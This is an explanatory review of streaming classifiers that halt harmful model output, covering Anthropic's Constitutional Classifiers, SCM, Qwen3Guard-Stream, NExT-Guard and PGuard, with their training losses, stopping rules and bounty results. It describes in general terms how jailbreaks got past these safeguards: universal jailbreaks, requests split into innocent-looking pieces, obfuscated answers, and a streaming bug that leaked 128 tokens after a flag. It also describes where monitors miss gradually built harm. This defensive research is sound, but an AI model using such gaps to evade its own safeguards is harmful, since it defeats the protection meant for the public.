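Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier that judges what the text means instead of matching patterns. It scores the text for risk after every token, rather than after each piece, and ends the stream once the score is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version, which was meant to keep people without expert training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

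Many such people would rely on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them.

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic gave the list to a language model that had not been trained to refuse, which wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads only the answer. To change the policy,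 the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### One label for every prefix

The output classifier is a language model with an added component called a value head. At each token, the value head turns the classifier's internal activations into a raw score, z, which the function σ converts into a probability. The calculation resembles a linear probe's, but the activations come from a separate model trained for this task. The classifier stores its work on earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to re-read the answer each time a new token arrives.

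Each training answer has one label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From the first t tokens, the classifier has to predict the label of all T tokens. If p_t is the predicted probability of harm, the training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regulariser, discouraging the classifier from fitting the harm labels too narrowly.

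A harmful answer of 400 tokens contributes 400 terms to the sum, all with the label 1, even if the first 300 tokens are harmless. The score at each token is therefore an estimate of the probability that the full answer will be harmful. Suppose 1,000 training answers share the same opening and 300 of them turn out to be harmful. The loss for that opening is lowest when the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. With a threshold below 0.3, the service would stop all 1,000 answers there, including 700 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it would have to wait for more text before stopping any of them.

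The value head also makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier worked better when it output its label as the next word after a written instruction. They used that method to classify prompts but kept the value head for answers because it made streaming simpler.

### From the latest score to the highest so far

A service that has stopped an answer can't restart it when the next score is low, so p_t should show whether any score so far has crossed the threshold. For this, p_t can be the running maximum, max σ(z_s) over all s up to t, instead of the simplest choice, the current token's score σ(z_t).

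Take an answer of four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The running maximum is 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The two choices give very different losses:

| Label of the answer | Loss with per-token scores | Loss with the running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2.62 | 7.01 |
| Harmful | 7.01 | 2.62 |

If the answer is harmless, the spike at the second token would have cut it off, so the running maximum counts that mistake at every later position, whereas per-token scores would count the low scores after the spike as correct. Those low scores don't matter for a harmful answer because the stream has already ended, but per-token scores would count them as mistakes.

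The running maximum is harder to train with, however. Training adjusts the classifier only through the token with the highest score, so in a long answer most tokens contribute nothing. Early on, the highest score may be little more than noise. Per-token scores give every position its own correction, which makes training stable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

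p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s).

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By then the scores are good enough for the maximum to fall on a meaningful token.

### The human test

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 were active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

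None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the graders required similar detail to the unprotected model, no single report answered more than five questions, though the most successful participant answered six across several reports. These figures may overstate the attackers' success, because the graders awarded points for listed topics, so a long, rambling answer could earn many points.

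The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the test, so the result shows only that strong protection was possible with a refusal rate too high for any product. An improved version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and blocked more of the recorded attacks, but the participants had not designed those attacks to beat it.

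The recorded attacks also give some idea of how much protection the output classifier added. In a random sample of them, 14% succeeded against Claude with only its normal safety training, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier, which acts before the model writes anything, provided most of the protection, but the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past it.

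### 128 tokens after the alarm

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens. That is roughly 100 English words, or two and a half seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. 100 words of technical instructions can cover several steps.

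The graders scored the text that reached the participant, which looks the same whether the detector missed the harm or the service kept streaming after the detector flagged it. Only comparing the flagged token with the last token delivered can distinguish the two failures. Without that comparison, Anthropic might have retrained a working classifier and left the fault in the service unfixed.

A test of the classifier alone would not have found the fault either, because it would assume that delivery ends at the flagged token. That is what had failed in the human test. Sharma and colleagues ran such a test separately, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, to check whether their output classifier stopped answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of them. Where only the output classifier had flagged an answer, they cut it at the first token that scored above the threshold and asked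 a language model whether the text up to that point was harmful. The text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The rate among answers that the output classifier stopped must be higher, because the input classifier had already blocked many attempts.

Other deployment errors have disabled the protection entirely, which a better loss function could not have prevented. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

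### The price of the version for everyday use

For everyday use, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on chemical weapons alone, starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5% on kinds of attempts left out of the training data. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had removed attempts that failed even against a model with no safety training.

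The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be 0.2 to 0.6 points. Chemists would have noticed the increase much more, because the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

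The researchers estimated that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate is based on Anthropic's price list and doesn't measure delay. In the traffic they sampled, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607, so processing the prompts made up most of the classifiers' work.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or get the model to give an answer that no one could recognise as harmful without seeing the prompt. The second weakness arises because one classifier checks only the prompt and the other only the answer, so neither has enough evidence when the harmful meaning depends on both.

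Such attacks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with another set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The size of the difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggested that attackers could find versions that damage the answers less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in the context of that prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. The existing input classifier worked well in this role, so it needed no special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier and raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

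### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues placed a lightweight check in front of a more intensive one. A false alarm from the first check only leads to a second check, so the first can flag far more exchanges than a service could acceptably refuse. In their first arrangement, a classifier about a third the size of the main one read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so it was the obvious part to replace.

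They replaced it with a linear probe that combines the activations from every layer of the model writing the answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculated that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

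z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision improves the result because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because they were more alike.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the stream pauses during the second check. If it doesn't, some text will reach the user before the final decision.

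### Averaging the scores over 16 tokens

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average raw score of the latest 16 tokens to keep an error on a single token from stopping a harmless answer. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, which converts to a probability of only 4%.

Averaging the scores over 16 tokens also delays the alarm. If the raw scores jump from −4 to +4 as soon as harmful text begins, the average reaches zero, or a probability of 50%, only at the eighth harmful token. At 50 tokens a second, that takes 0.16 seconds. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results in the paper's tests.

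In actual use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average. Older tokens gradually lose influence, and the system has to store only one number between tokens.

### Letting an innocent prefix stay innocent

The probe has the same problem with labels as the first output classifier. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about pesticides and only one goes on to give a synthesis route, the older loss pushes the paragraph's score towards 0.5.

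SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream, two other streaming classifiers, avoid this by learning from labels on individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues kept one label per exchange and changed how much each position counts:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ).

Here z̄_t is the averaged raw score at token t. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The number τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

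Suppose the probe gives the opening pesticide paragraph an average score of −4 and the synthesis route +3. Each position in the synthesis route then counts e^7, or about 1,100, times as much as one in the opening paragraph. The probe can therefore score the opening low with almost no increase in training loss, even though the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". If the probe misses the harm and scores every position equally low, all positions have the same weight and training raises all the scores. As the harmful part begins to score higher than the rest, it gains most of the weight.

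The same formula penalizes false alarms in harmless exchanges. If 500 positions score −4 and one scores +3, that position gets 69% of the total weight. This weighting matches how the probe works in a live stream, where a single high average can trigger an escalation. In tests, the probe did better with the new loss and averaging than with either the running maximum or the gradual transition from the 2025 paper.

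On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, roughly 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe. But the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, so an alarm on the last token of a complete recipe would count as a block. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. Tests with human attackers are better evidence here, because the graders score the answers that participants obtain.

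### OpenAI's first question is about the subject

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute to decide which content needs one that takes more, but its first check looks for a subject, whereas Anthropic's first stage tries to detect the harmful exchange or jailbreak attempt itself. Cunningham and colleagues draw on OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the safety reports the company publishes with its products. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes the first tier as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it.

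The subject of an answer is usually clear much earlier than its purpose. An answer that opens with a paragraph about pesticides is about toxicology, whether or not a synthesis route follows. A topic check can therefore send the exchange to the second tier before any harmful content appears, without having to predict how the answer will end. The disadvantage is that homework on cell division also goes to the second classifier, which needs more compute, so total compute rises with the number of biology questions users ask.

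The two designs probably also miss different things. A topic check has to recognise biology, so it should be weakest when the wording hides the subject. Anthropic's probe can in principle detect signs of a jailbreak even when the subject is unclear, but it may allow an openly biological question that seems innocent. Cunningham and colleagues did not test the two systems against each other, so their results don't show which design lets less harm through.

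### What the attack rates show

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four of their systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
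|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four. It uses about 29 times less than the separate classifiers it replaced. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

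The final system also has the lowest attack rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is stronger, because the three systems that did so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the separate classifiers' rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the protected models, some of the questions and the rewards changed between tests.

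Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The first generation was therefore open to universal jailbreaks, although the 2025 test had found none. Participants found no such attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none on the two-classifier system that fully matched an unprotected model's detail, but experts outside the bounty programme later produced universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists.

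The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about 50 of every 100,000 queries would have been refused.

Anthropic presents the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two systems in between refused less than the final one. Some of the flagged queries may have deserved a refusal, so 0.05% is not strictly a false-positive rate.

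### What runs in late 2026

Anthropic's current models still use real-time classifiers, but a flag no longer always stops the answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the service sends the request to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than it would if the service refused.

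That made it easier for Anthropic to accept many false alarms. It released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the classifier still blocked some material that was very probably harmless.

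Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, for beneficial work in those fields. In its August account, Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems trained from a constitution but does not mention a probe, so it is unclear whether the 2026 design is still in use.

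Anthropic can retrain a classifier against an attack it knows about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that one jailbreak had prompted US export controls and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. Finding unknown attacks has also become much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best human entries from its bounties that year, using eight questions and three generations of its production biology classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

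Those results make the earlier figures for hours of human effort a poor guide to how long a well-equipped attacker would need. They don't show that the system found a universal jailbreak, because an answer that beats the best human entry may still be incomplete.

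## SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream: labelling each token as it is written

In 2025, Li and colleagues built the streaming content monitor (SCM), and Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard-Stream. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, both learn from a label on every token, so their training data also marks where in an answer the harm is.

### Moderators trained on complete answers

SCM is designed for unfinished text, which moderators trained on complete answers classify badly. Li and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to classify complete answers, then tested each on complete answers and on prefixes. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the moderator flags). The largest version,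 with 7 billion parameters, scored 92.8 out of 100 on complete answers and 78.6 on prefixes.

False alarms caused this drop. On prefixes, the 7B moderator caught 98.4% of the harmful answers but also flagged 36.8% of the harmless ones, up from 6.7% when it read them whole, even though it flagged an answer only after ten tokens had each scored at least 0.9.

### How FineHarm labels words

Training on prefixes requires labels for individual tokens, so Li and colleagues created FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and answers in which the answers total about 8.8 million words. Some answers came from an existing safety dataset. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote others, and three moderation systems classified those by majority vote.

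A language model then split each answer into sentences and marked the harmful ones. Within those sentences, a program labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words in the dataset count as harmless. In "Guess the password and read her email", the words labelled harmful would be "guess", "password", "read" and "email".

These labels are crude, since "password" is no more harmful here than on a help page. Li and colleagues also tried two ways of finding the harmful words directly. One compared how likely an uncensored model and a safety-trained model were to write each word. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the answer was harmless. The researchers inspected the results and found that neither method gave reasonable labels. A 1.5B version of SCM scored 97.9 with the part-of-speech labels, against 89.9 and 92.8 with the other two.

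In FineHarm, harmful answers almost always follow harmful prompts. All but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers respond to harmful prompts, as do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers. A detector that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt, without reading the answer, would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones. The 7B moderator's results on prefixes were almost the same, so it may have reacted mostly to the subject of the request, which even a refusal tends to mention.

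### How SCM learns and when it stops

SCM adds two small components to Qwen2.5. The token scorer rates each token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The holistic scorer rates the complete answer from the activations at its last token. Both rely on the same underlying model, so training it to judge complete answers also gives the token scorer some information about how an answer is likely to end. The training loss is

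L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic.

L_tok and L_hol are the binary cross-entropy losses of the two scorers, and α and β set the weights. L_logic penalises one kind of contradiction between the scorers, a harmful answer without a harmful token:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_max).

Here c_hol is the holistic score and c_max is the highest token score. If c_hol is 0.9 and c_max is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising one token's score to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. If c_hol is only 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.11 whatever the token scores are, so it does little to prevent false alarms in harmless answers. Without this loss term, the 7B version's recall fell from 97.2% to 92.4%.

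After training, Li and colleagues remove the holistic scorer. SCM then counts the tokens that score at or above a threshold and stops the answer when the count reaches k. The tokens don't have to be adjacent. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users more. Their main results use k = 4.

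With that setting, the 7B version of SCM reached a macro F1 of 97.5 on unfinished answers, compared with 92.8 for the same-sized moderator that read complete answers. The smaller versions scored within 0.3 points of the full-answer moderators of the same size. The 7B comparison overstates SCM's advantage, because the 7B full-answer moderator also scored lower than the 1.5B one.

SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. The average harmful answer in FineHarm has 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. Li and colleagues do not compare the stopping points with where the harm begins, so the 18% does not measure how much harmful text a reader would see. Any share of those 75 words, from none to all, could be part of a harmful procedure.

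### Qwen3Guard-Stream: finding the harm onset

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of moderator. Qwen3Guard-Gen generates a written verdict on complete text. Qwen3Guard-Stream attaches two classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. The prompt head classifies the prompt once it is complete, and the application can end the exchange at that point. The response head gives a verdict at every token of the answer.

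Each verdict is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. To find examples, the team trained a strict classifier and a loose one on half of the data and ran both on the other half. They labelled text controversial where the two classifiers disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On one set of prompts with tolerant labels, the 8B version's F1 was 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode. On a set with stricter labels, it was 85.7 in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode.

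Zhao and colleagues label the harm onset in a training answer by testing each prefix twice. Several language models first write continuations of the prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the resulting answers. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefix alone, without predicting what comes next. The onset is the first token at which the prefix fails both tests.

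The second test is needed because some models continue harmless openings in harmful ways. For example, if 18 of 20 continuations of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" give a dangerous procedure, that prefix fails the first test. But the larger model should not classify those words as unsafe, so the onset comes later.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's method treats tokens before the onset as safe and gives all later tokens the label of the whole answer. One answer in the FineHarm dataset sorts some numbers, writes a poem, explains how to break into an email account and ends with a breakfast recipe. FineHarm's method labels the recipe harmless, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream's would label it unsafe. This makes no difference to a service that stops at the first flag, because the stream should end before the recipe.

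Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. At 50 tokens a second, waiting for the second token adds 0.02 seconds. On English answers, the 8B version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. Zhao and colleagues put the typical loss at about two points, but the smallest model, 0.6B, fell from 74.8 to 64.4 on prompts in many languages.

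To measure the delay, human annotators marked the sentence in which each of 813 answers became unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream first flagged a token in that sentence in 86.0% of cases. A flag on the sentence's last word would also count, so the user could see most of the sentence before it was flagged. Detection was slower in 569 samples that included the model's reasoning. In about 66.8% of those, Qwen3Guard-Stream found the unsafe content within 128 tokens, or about two and a half seconds.

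Zhao and colleagues also connected the 4B version to CARE, which responds to a flag by going back to an earlier point in the answer and having the model try again. They set it to buffer 40 tokens and allow up to five retries. The share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A false alarm therefore causes a short delay and a rewritten passage rather than the loss of the whole answer.

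### One answer under five stopping rules

Suppose someone asks how to find out whom a partner is texting, and the chatbot writes, "Spying on partners is illegal. But you could unlock her phone and copy her messages." The harm onset is "unlock". The scores below are invented, and a token is flagged if it scores at least 0.7.

| Token | Score | Flags so far | Flags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
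| on partners is illegal. | all below 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| But you could | all below 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| unlock | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| her | 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| phone | 0.90 | 4 | 3 |
| and | 0.78 | 5 | 4 |
| copy | 0.92 | 6 | 5 |
| her | 0.88 | 7 | 6 |
| messages | 0.95 | 8 | 7 |
| . | 0.90 | 9 | 8 |

If each token reaches the screen before its score is ready, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Stop after | Last token shown | Exposure |
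|---|---|---|
| One flag | Spying | 0 tokens |
| Two in a row | her | 2 tokens |
| Four in total | phone | 3 tokens |
| Four in a row | and | 4 tokens |
| Ten in total | The answer finishes | 8 tokens |

The one-flag rule has no exposure here, but it would also stop a harmless answer that began "Spying on partners is illegal" and went on to recommend a counsellor. The other rules would let that answer through as long as its remaining tokens scored low. Each rule requires more evidence than the one above it and exposes more of the harmful answer. The last rule never stops the harmful answer, because it ends with only nine flags.

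The stopping rule also has to suit the labels. A monitor trained on FineHarm would give low scores to "her" and "and". It might flag "Spying", "unlock", "phone", "copy" and "messages", but no two of those are adjacent, so a rule that needs two flagged tokens in a row would never stop the answer. SCM's rule, which needs four in total, would stop it at "copy". Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule suits labels that stay harmful after the onset, because a monitor trained on them produces long runs of high scores.

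A running total of flags can only grow, so false flags add up over a long answer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless token in 500, and the errors are independent. About 57% of harmless answers with 2,000 tokens would have at least four flags, but only about 0.8% would have two in a row. Real errors cluster, so runs are more common than this estimate. Harmless answers in FineHarm average only 216 words, so a k chosen on that dataset may be too low for a service that writes long reports.

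### Reading the writing model's activations

SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream are separate language models, so the service has to run a second model on every answer. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a large guard model made serving up to 2.7 times as expensive as running the writing model alone. Several detectors from 2026 avoid most of the added cost by reusing activations from the model that writes the answer, as Anthropic's probe does.

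In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) train small probes to score each token from those activations. Each check takes less than a millisecond, while a model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. A probe on a single middle layer reproduces most decisions of a strong guard model. The probe can also copy the guard's mistakes, so this agreement does not show that it is accurate. Shu and colleagues describe it as a low-cost substitute optimised for speed rather than accuracy.

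NExT-Guard does without token labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers run complete safe and unsafe examples through the model and record each feature's highest value in each example. They then score feature j by how well it separates the two groups:

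s_j = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

If a feature averages 2.0 in unsafe examples and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4, its score is 1.5. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total is too high. A developer who changes the safety policy can select new features without relabelling any tokens.

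The main version of NExT-Guard reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-Gen, so a second model still has to run. Fang and colleagues also tried it on plain Qwen3-8B, which has no safety-classification training, and got F1 scores of 80 to 85 on three sets of answers. It is therefore plausible that NExT-Guard could read the activations of the model writing the answer instead.

PGuard labels each token as it is written, and works with answer-writing models of up to 122 billion parameters. It combines activations from three layers, with weights that change from token to token. The simplest version judges each token separately, while two others keep a memory of earlier tokens. On one 9B model, memory raised the average F1 on answers from 79.5 to as much as 86.0. Lin and colleagues label segments of an answer instead of single tokens, because judging harm often requires reading a whole passage.

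Memory also makes the scores steadier. In one test, about 93% of the samples flagged by versions with one kind of memory had at least 50 high-scoring tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for versions without memory. A service that uses memory could require a longer run of flags without missing many more answers, but the extra tokens it waits for could be violating text.

On the 122B model, PGuard reduced the number of tokens the server could generate per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. The reduction is small partly because PGuard reports a score only every ten tokens. Its memory still updates at every token, and the longest wait for the next score is nine tokens, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

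### Sending flagged answers to a slower judge

PGuard can also pass flagged text to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In a test with jailbreak prompts, this raised precision on answers from 95% to 100%. Recall stayed at 86.4% because PGuard doesn't pass on the harmful answers it misses. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 22 harmful answers, in which case YuFeng-XGuard would have corrected only one false alarm.

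The saving depends on how much text PGuard flags. It flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and the judge reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. Real conversations are harder to classify. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that Lin and colleagues used as harmless traffic, versions of PGuard built on smaller models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of answers, so the judge would have to read about one in 20.

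Lin and colleagues let the operator decide whether the stream pauses for the judge. If the stream continues, the judge's delay has the same effect as in background scanning, but pausing interrupts every harmless answer that PGuard flags.

### Results on the same test sets

F1 scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the test sets have the same name. On SafeRLHF, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 61.7 in tests by Fang and colleagues and 93.0 in tests by Lin and colleagues, so the two teams probably used different data or labels. Lin and colleagues tested all the systems below on the same answers:

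| Detector | Average F1, eight test sets | Harmless answers to alarming-sounding prompts flagged | WildChat answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, reads complete answers | 86.6 | 1.63% | 3.94% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 83.0 | 0.45% | 1.94% |
| SCM 7B | 78.2 | 6.24% | 9.06% |
| NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 44.13% | 8.10% |
| PGuard with memory (EMA) on Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 4.48% | 4.43% |

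PGuard's developers ran this comparison, so its high score needs independent confirmation. PGuard came close to the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard but raised more false alarms than either version of Qwen3Guard. SCM scored 97.3 on FineHarm but only 59.0 on XSTest, where the prompts sound more alarming than they are. Four moderators that read complete answers scored between 97.1 and 99.1 on FineHarm, so a high score there is weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

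NExT-Guard had looked much stronger in its developers' tests, averaging 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 75.7 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The whole lead came from one set, SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream was slightly ahead on the other two combined. Lin and colleagues had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves and ran it on plain Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen3Guard-Gen, so it may be capable of better results than they found.

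Fang and colleagues also argue that detectors trained on token labels react to keywords. In 300 unsafe answers, SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to raise a flag before the point where human annotators had marked the unsafe content as starting, while NExT-Guard raised one close to that point. Flagging a harmful answer early reduces exposure, so the objection matters only if the detectors also stop harmless answers for the same reason. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SCM stopped many harmless answers, but Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped fewer than any other system in the table.

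### Harm without a harmful token

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a headache to take two paracetamol tablets four times a day. Three paragraphs later, it recommends the full dose of a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Each recommendation could come from the leaflet in the box, and no word or sentence is harmful by itself, but following both recommendations could lead to an overdose.

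A token classifier can in principle detect this, because its activations at the name of the remedy also depend on the earlier advice, but the training labels make it difficult. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences was itself labelled harmful. This rule would remove answers that are harmful only because of how their sentences combine. They kept 12,837 of the 14,064 harmful answers they had collected, dropping about 9%. If the labelling model had marked the sentence about the remedy as harmful, SCM would have learned to treat "cold" and "remedy" as signs of harm, although these words are harmless in almost every other answer.

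Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels suit such cases better because the larger model judges the whole prefix. It could place the onset at the name of the remedy if it knew the ingredients and noticed the overlap. But when Zhao and colleagues measured the delay, they left out answers on which their annotators disagreed, and Fang and colleagues chose answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate. Their timing results therefore apply to harm with a clear starting point, and harm that builds gradually could take much longer to detect.

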